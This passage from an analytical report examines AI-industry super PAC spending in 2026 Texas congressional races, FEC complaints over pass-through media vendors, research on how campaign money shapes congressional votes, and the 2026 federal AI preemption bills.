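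Estimates of the AI industry's political spending therefore depend partly on what donors choose to reveal. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It could include gifts to the nondisclosing groups only if those gifts had become public some other way.

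### Does it matter if voters know the donors?

Experiments suggest that a group's ad can be less effective when researchers tell people about the group's donors. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants an attack ad from an outside group and told some of them about its donors. Those participants supported the attacked candidate more than people who saw only the ad did.

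For *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler varied who sponsored an ad and what participants learned about the donors. An attack from an unknown group was more effective than one from a candidate, but disclosing the donors removed that advantage. Groups that relied on small donors did not necessarily do better than groups that relied on large ones.

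These results may not apply fully to American Mission. Its Texas ads praised candidates, while both experiments were about attacks. The participants were also given the donor information, while television viewers almost always have to look for it. The experiments are better evidence for putting donors' names in the ad than for publishing them in a report weeks later.

Voters in the 10th district could hear about the donors from Ben Bius, who attacked Gober over them and lost heavily. His loss is weak evidence that voters didn't mind the donors, because few may have heard his attacks.

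### The company that received the money

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. For its ads, American Mission reported paying only Summit Ridge Media Group. The company received everything American Mission spent on the four Texas candidates, and all $4,123,003 of its independent expenditures up to 20 April.

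Summit Ridge registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, six weeks before the first Gober payment. Its address is a box at a mail centre in Reno, Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for it and no clients except American Mission and American Mission Florida, which also gets all its money from Leading the Future. The payments cover television and digital ads, text messages, consulting and website services. They also include a $2,500 "bank fee", which is an unusual charge from a media company.

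Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, similarly paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC $6,499,447, or 96.8% of its spending. Lantern registered in Delaware on the same day as Summit Ridge and also used a rented mailbox in Nevada.

The complaint puts Summit Ridge's share of American Mission's spending at 94.4%, which is slightly too low because it includes only independent expenditures. Adding $29,879 for overheads brings the company's total to $4,152,882, or 95.1% of the $4,366,188 that American Mission had spent.

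Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern were payment clearinghouses that hid the firms doing the work. Knowing those firms' names would help the public check whether a super PAC was independent of the candidate it supported. A consultant who works for both can pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC, and its ads may then count as illegally coordinated. There is no evidence that this happened in Texas, but the filings don't contain enough information for outsiders to check.

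The reports also can't show whether the network's leaders profited from the ads. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Targeted Victory, co-leader Zac Moffatt's consulting firm, received any of this money, but if it had, the reports would still list only Summit Ridge.

Voters can also check the public files that television stations must keep on the political ads they sell. These files often name the agency that booked the airtime. A determined researcher might identify some of the buyers this way, but probably not the people who wrote and filmed the ads.

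### Did American Mission break the law?

The law does not say whether a committee must also name the firms that its own contractor pays. The FEC addressed this in 1983, when Walter Mondale's presidential campaign asked whether it could report its payments to a media company, Consultants '84, without listing everyone the company paid in turn. In the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983), the commission agreed that it could, and gave several reasons:

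- Consultants '84 was legally separate from the campaign, and its principals held no staff position there.
- The two sides were negotiating at arm's length, as independent businesses would.
- The company did not have to devote its "full efforts" to the campaign and expected to have other clients.

Summit Ridge compares worst on the last point, because all its known clients depend on Leading the Future for their money and it does not seem to be looking for other clients. It is a separate legal entity, but nobody outside the network knows who owns or runs it, so the public can't tell whether its staff overlap with American Mission's. Campaign Legal Center concedes that the public record doesn't show whether Summit Ridge has any officers or employees of its own.

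The evidence on arm's-length dealing is also indirect. Campaign Legal Center argues that a company formed ten weeks after practically its only customer is too dependent on that customer to negotiate impartially. Lantern's matching registration makes it likely that someone in the network set up both companies. But a contract with normal commercial terms could weaken the argument, and the public hasn't seen one.

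The complaint also relies on past cases in which the FEC did require more disclosure. In one, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid for phone calls through his media firm to hide his campaign's use of a company linked to David Duke, a white supremacist. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a contractor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. Neither the media firm nor the contractor had any part in the work it was paying for.

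American Mission's best defence comes from Campaign Legal Center's 2020 complaint about Donald Trump's re-election campaign. The campaign and a joint fundraising committee had reported paying about $774 million to American Made Media Consultants, which then paid other firms. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* recommended finding reason to believe that both had misreported who received the money. The commissioners split 3–3, according to the FEC's *MUR #7784*, and later voted 4–2 to close the case.

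The three who voted against pursuing it, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, took a much narrower view of the law in their *Statement of Reasons*. They argued that a committee has to look past its contractor only if the contractor is a "mere conduit" for someone who is not involved in the services it provides. They read the Mondale opinion as ruling on one set of facts, without creating minimum requirements for everyone else.

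They also pointed out that campaigns in both parties had used similar arrangements for decades. Ronald Reagan's 1984 campaign bought its advertising through the Tuesday Team, a company that existed only for that election and had two clients, the campaign and the Republican National Committee. The FEC audited the campaign and did not object. This precedent is awkward for Campaign Legal Center because Summit Ridge also has two known clients.

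The Trump campaign's case was better documented, though. The campaign and its contractor gave the FEC sworn statements and a contract saying that the contractor managed the other firms. Dickerson and colleagues relied on these when they found that the contractor did real work. American Mission may have similar evidence, but it has not made any public.

Campaign Legal Center took the Trump case to court and lost, but the judges did not decide which test was right. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because the three commissioners had also cited limited resources and other discretionary reasons, which courts cannot review (FEC, 2024). Another commissioner had objected in a separate FEC statement that no such discretion had been exercised, since a motion to dismiss the case on that ground had failed.

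The complaint against American Mission therefore looks fairly strong under the Mondale factors and much weaker under the narrower "mere conduit" test. To meet that test, Campaign Legal Center would need evidence that American Mission hired the ad firms itself and used Summit Ridge only to pay them. The FEC could obtain that evidence by investigating, but it must first find reason to believe American Mission broke the law.

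Paying one main contractor is common. CREW's *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes* counted more than 570 campaigns that gave over half their spending to a single vendor in the 2020 elections. Paying a new company with no visible business is more suspicious, but the AI network is not the only group accused of doing so. Campaign Legal Center's *Pop-Up Super PAC Illegally Concealed Political Ad Spending, CLC Alleges* (2026) made a similar allegation against Lead Left PAC, which was active in Democratic primaries in Texas and two other states, nine days after the center's complaint about American Mission.

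The network does not appear to have answered the allegations publicly. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment in October and had by then routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. American Mission did not change how it reported its spending after the complaint. It disclosed another $550,701 in payments to Summit Ridge in June, for Senate races in Oklahoma and Alabama, and named the company again in July (American Mission, 2026).

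### Why the FEC has not acted

The FEC has six seats and needs at least four members to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, before American Mission existed, and had only two members throughout the Texas campaign. Its staff could still publish spending reports and ask about missing information, but the commission could not act on complaints.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) was close to regaining its quorum in December 2026. A Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them (2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

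Even with four members, the FEC may not investigate American Mission. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* notes that it takes four commissioners to open an investigation, so the two Democrats and the two new Republicans, Stow and Woodson, would all have to agree. If either Republican shared the view that Dickerson and two colleagues took in 2022, there would be no investigation. Those three have since left the commission, and Stow and Woodson are free to read the law differently.

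The complaint is also one of more than 300 cases awaiting a decision. Nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, so the FEC has reason to take those up first. The limit for American Mission's earliest Texas payments falls around the end of 2030, after two more congressional elections.

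## Can the spending change AI law?

American Mission's spending in Texas is unlikely to change federal AI law soon. The four winners will be newcomers in the minority party, and during 2026 the leading proposals in Congress moved away from preemption, the network's main goal. The spending could matter more in later years, because the four may keep their seats for a long time and other members may have noticed how much the network can spend.

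### How the money could influence Congress

Experts interviewed by The Texas Tribune described three ways that election spending might affect AI policy: it can help elect people who already agree with the industry, make the candidates it supports grateful, or deter others from opposing the industry.

Brian Roberts, a professor, thinks the AI groups are trying to elect "kindred spirits". He said the groups could count on such members to vote consistently.

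Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, said the money would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides about AI. Tiffany Muller, who runs End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, said the super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment". Neither said exactly how the money would influence members of Congress.

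Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that candidates usually notice who spends on their behalf. He also thought the industry's money could influence members of Congress it had never helped, because those members "may be afraid of making them angry".

### Electing people who already agree

Research gives Roberts's explanation good support. In *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?* (1997), Stephen Bronars and John Lott studied members of Congress who were about to retire. They received much less money in their last term but voted much as they had before. If donations had been buying their votes, the votes should have changed when the donations fell.

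*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) compared House districts that a party had barely won with districts it had barely lost. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of districts are otherwise similar. How a member voted depended heavily on which party had won the seat. Members did not change their voting when the other party became a stronger threat in their district.

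Campaign spending can have a large effect on AI law if it changes who wins. But American Mission's ads probably did not decide any of the four seats, and most of the losing Republicans did not clearly disagree with the winners about AI.

The new members may not vote very differently from their predecessors either. The three retiring Republicans, Michael McCaul, Morgan Luttrell and Jodey Arrington, all voted for the House version of Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, which contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Those votes are weak evidence of their views on AI, since the moratorium was a small part of a huge bill. Arrington has since made his views clearer. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that he argued in September for leaning towards innovation when regulating AI. Replacing him with Tom Sell therefore probably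 gains the network little.

Only the 32nd district changed parties, and it did so because Republicans had redrawn it.

### Winning gratitude

The evidence that money changes how members of Congress vote is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, a 2003 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes. In about three quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes in the opposite direction from the one expected. The paper's own analysis compared the same members over time and found that party, voters' preferences and members' own beliefs explained almost all of how members voted.

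Jorgensen's research, however, suggests that money can influence votes in Congress. With Thomas Ferguson and Jie Chen, he studied House Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 and later voted on whether to weaken them. Their *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* (2020) found that each $100,000 from the financial industry raised the odds of a vote for the banks' side by 13.9%. For example, $100,000 would raise a member's chance of voting that way from 20% to about 22%.

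This design rules out many other explanations because it follows the same people in the same party and mostly the same districts. But banks may have given more to members who were already moving toward the banks' position. The study also concerned contributions, while American Mission bought ads that the candidates did not control. American Mission spent more than $100,000 on each of the four candidates, but they may not value those ads as much as money in their own campaign accounts.

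Money may be more effective at gaining access to lawmakers than at changing their votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) reports an experiment in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people. All of these people were donors, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Those offices made the member or senior staff available three to four times as often as the others.

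Access could matter a lot on a technical subject like AI. A new member may have no settled view on whether a federal safety law should override California's, and whoever explains the issue first may have an advantage. But the network's backers would probably get meetings without American Mission, because OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are important enough.

The spending on Nathaniel Moran is the best sign that the network wanted goodwill as well as new allies. His seat was safe, so American Mission almost certainly didn't think he needed help. He is also not an obvious opponent of regulation. In *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, Irwin (2026) called him arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety and transparency. Moran is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first such job in a House member's personal office. Goodwill from him could help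 the network even if he never becomes a reliable vote.

### Warning other members

The network could use threats to influence far more members than the few it supports. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model this kind of threat in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group threatens to fund a politician's opponent unless the politician does what the group wants. If the politician gives in, the group does not have to spend the money, so its spending shows only a small part of its influence.

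The model also predicts that groups with narrow interests will give mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily. Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990, and American Mission's choices in Texas fit it too. But a group that only wanted access to future members would make the same choices, so the pattern does not show that anyone felt threatened.

The best evidence on independent expenditures comes from the states. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision struck down bans on corporate independent spending in about half the states. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, 2021) compared these states with those that had never had a ban. The states that lost their bans later adopted more business-friendly policies on issues that matter to companies generally, but not on issues that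 matter little to them. The study doesn't show whether this happened because new members were elected or because legislators were grateful for the spending or afraid of it, and state legislatures may be easier to influence than Congress. Still, the results are a reason not to dismiss the spending just because individual votes are hard to trace to it.

The threat of super PAC spending works only if politicians believe it, and the 2026 elections made it less believable. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto super PAC Fairshake had helped unseat in 2024, won a Senate seat again in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of crypto's power in Congress came from members' fear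 of its super PACs, and that members now have less reason to fear them.

Leading the Future also lost its most expensive competitive race of the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

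Alex Bores lost in New York, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not get an ally in his place. The defeat may therefore be a weaker warning to other politicians than it seems. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he made AI super PAC money an issue in his campaign and planned to keep working on AI policy.

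Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, and its donors can afford to give much more. A member of Congress in a competitive primary may therefore still prefer not to risk becoming a target of its spending.

### Federal AI policy in 2026

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". This was very close to what Leading the Future wanted.

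Soon afterwards, in April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

In June, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose safety requirements on the largest AI developers and override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as setting uniform standards for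 transparency, audits and incident reports.

By early December there were three major bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| 2026 | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| March | White House framework | Override laws that "impose undue burdens" |
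| June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Override state laws for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act | Set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork |
| December | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act (draft) | Leave stronger state laws in place |

All three December bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and would set no binding federal safety standards. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

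The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Public First network supported her in her primary. None of the Republicans American Mission supported in Texas has sponsored or cosponsored any of the three. Maloy had already worked on AI regulation before the network helped her, so its money probably did not create her position, but it did help a member who is now pushing for stronger safeguards.

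Trump himself has been inconsistent on AI. In September he called fears that it could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

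Trump's administration has become more involved in regulating AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, its current approach already amounts to approving advanced models before release, and a White House task force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Loyalty to Trump is now a less useful guide to a member's future votes than it was when American Mission chose its candidates, because a Republican who follows him could support either light regulation or fairly strict controls.

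Republicans in Congress do not always follow Trump on AI. Knox (2026) reports in *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI* that Roy, a conservative House member from Texas, wanted Congress to take the lead instead of the president. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, spent part of September pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

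### Should there be one national rule?

The network argues that conflicting state requirements and competition with China justify a single federal rule. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that Congress should act urgently because AI is still in its "early innings" but is spreading quickly.

The argument about conflicting requirements is the stronger one. A federal law can either set a minimum standard that states may exceed or bar them from setting stricter rules. The December bills allow stricter state laws, so companies would still have to track different rules. Only a federal law that overrides stricter state laws would give the network what it wants.

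The argument about China depends on how much state laws slow AI companies down. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires disclosure, which seems unlikely to end the US lead. Foxhall and Dey report that when Arrington argued in September for competing with China, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed told him it was a false argument.

Defenders of state AI laws reply that states act while Congress waits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The leaders of both chambers of the Texas legislature have made data centres a priority for 2027.

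Many of these defenders would accept a national law if it were strong enough. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He opposed the June draft because states had already done more to protect children and consumers. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but said its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

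### What can four new members do?

Roberts told the Tribune that the effect on policy would depend on which party controlled the House and which committees the new members joined. Party control turned out unfavorably for the network, because Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and will decide which bills get hearings and votes.

Four members are less than 1% of the House. KPRC AM 950's *Newly Elected Democrats Arrive On Capitol Hill* (2026) reported a projection that Democrats would hold more than 250 of the 435 seats. Even if every Republican supported a preemption bill, it would then need more than 30 Democratic votes to pass the House. Supporters can force a vote against the wishes of House leaders by collecting 218 signatures, but that would also require more than 30 Democrats.

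Four votes can matter when the House is closely divided. In May 2025, it passed the bill containing the AI moratorium 215 to 214. If the projection is right, the new House will not be nearly as closely divided.

The four also have no seniority. Party leaders usually give newcomers less sought-after committee seats, and a minority party has fewer seats to give. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation, is especially hard for a new member to join. *Texans Fallon, Gill, Gooden, Jackson seek top committee posts* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that the Texas Republicans competing for their party's top committee posts are all sitting members.

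Chris Gober may have more influence than the other three. Dayen reports that Gober and Elon Musk's America PAC sponsored a party in September for 33 Republican House candidates. The new Republican class is small, so someone who already knows its members and has spent years as a lawyer for the party could become prominent in it fairly quickly. That influence would come from his career and his connection to Musk, not from American Mission's ads.

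Republicans will still have some power over AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats who want new safety rules may have to offer Republicans something in return, most obviously preemption of state AI laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) expects different state laws to remain but considers a federal standard possible. Party leaders and committee members would negotiate such a deal, and the four Texans would mostly just vote on it.

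None of the four candidates appears to have commented publicly on preemption since winning. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and unpassed bills expire with the current Congress. The sponsors would therefore have to introduce all three December proposals in the new Congress before the four could vote on them.

The network says it is planning for the longer term. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that it was building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A member who holds a safe seat for ten or twenty years can become a committee chair, and Republicans will probably win back the House within that time. But Congress may have settled the main questions about AI and state law long before then.
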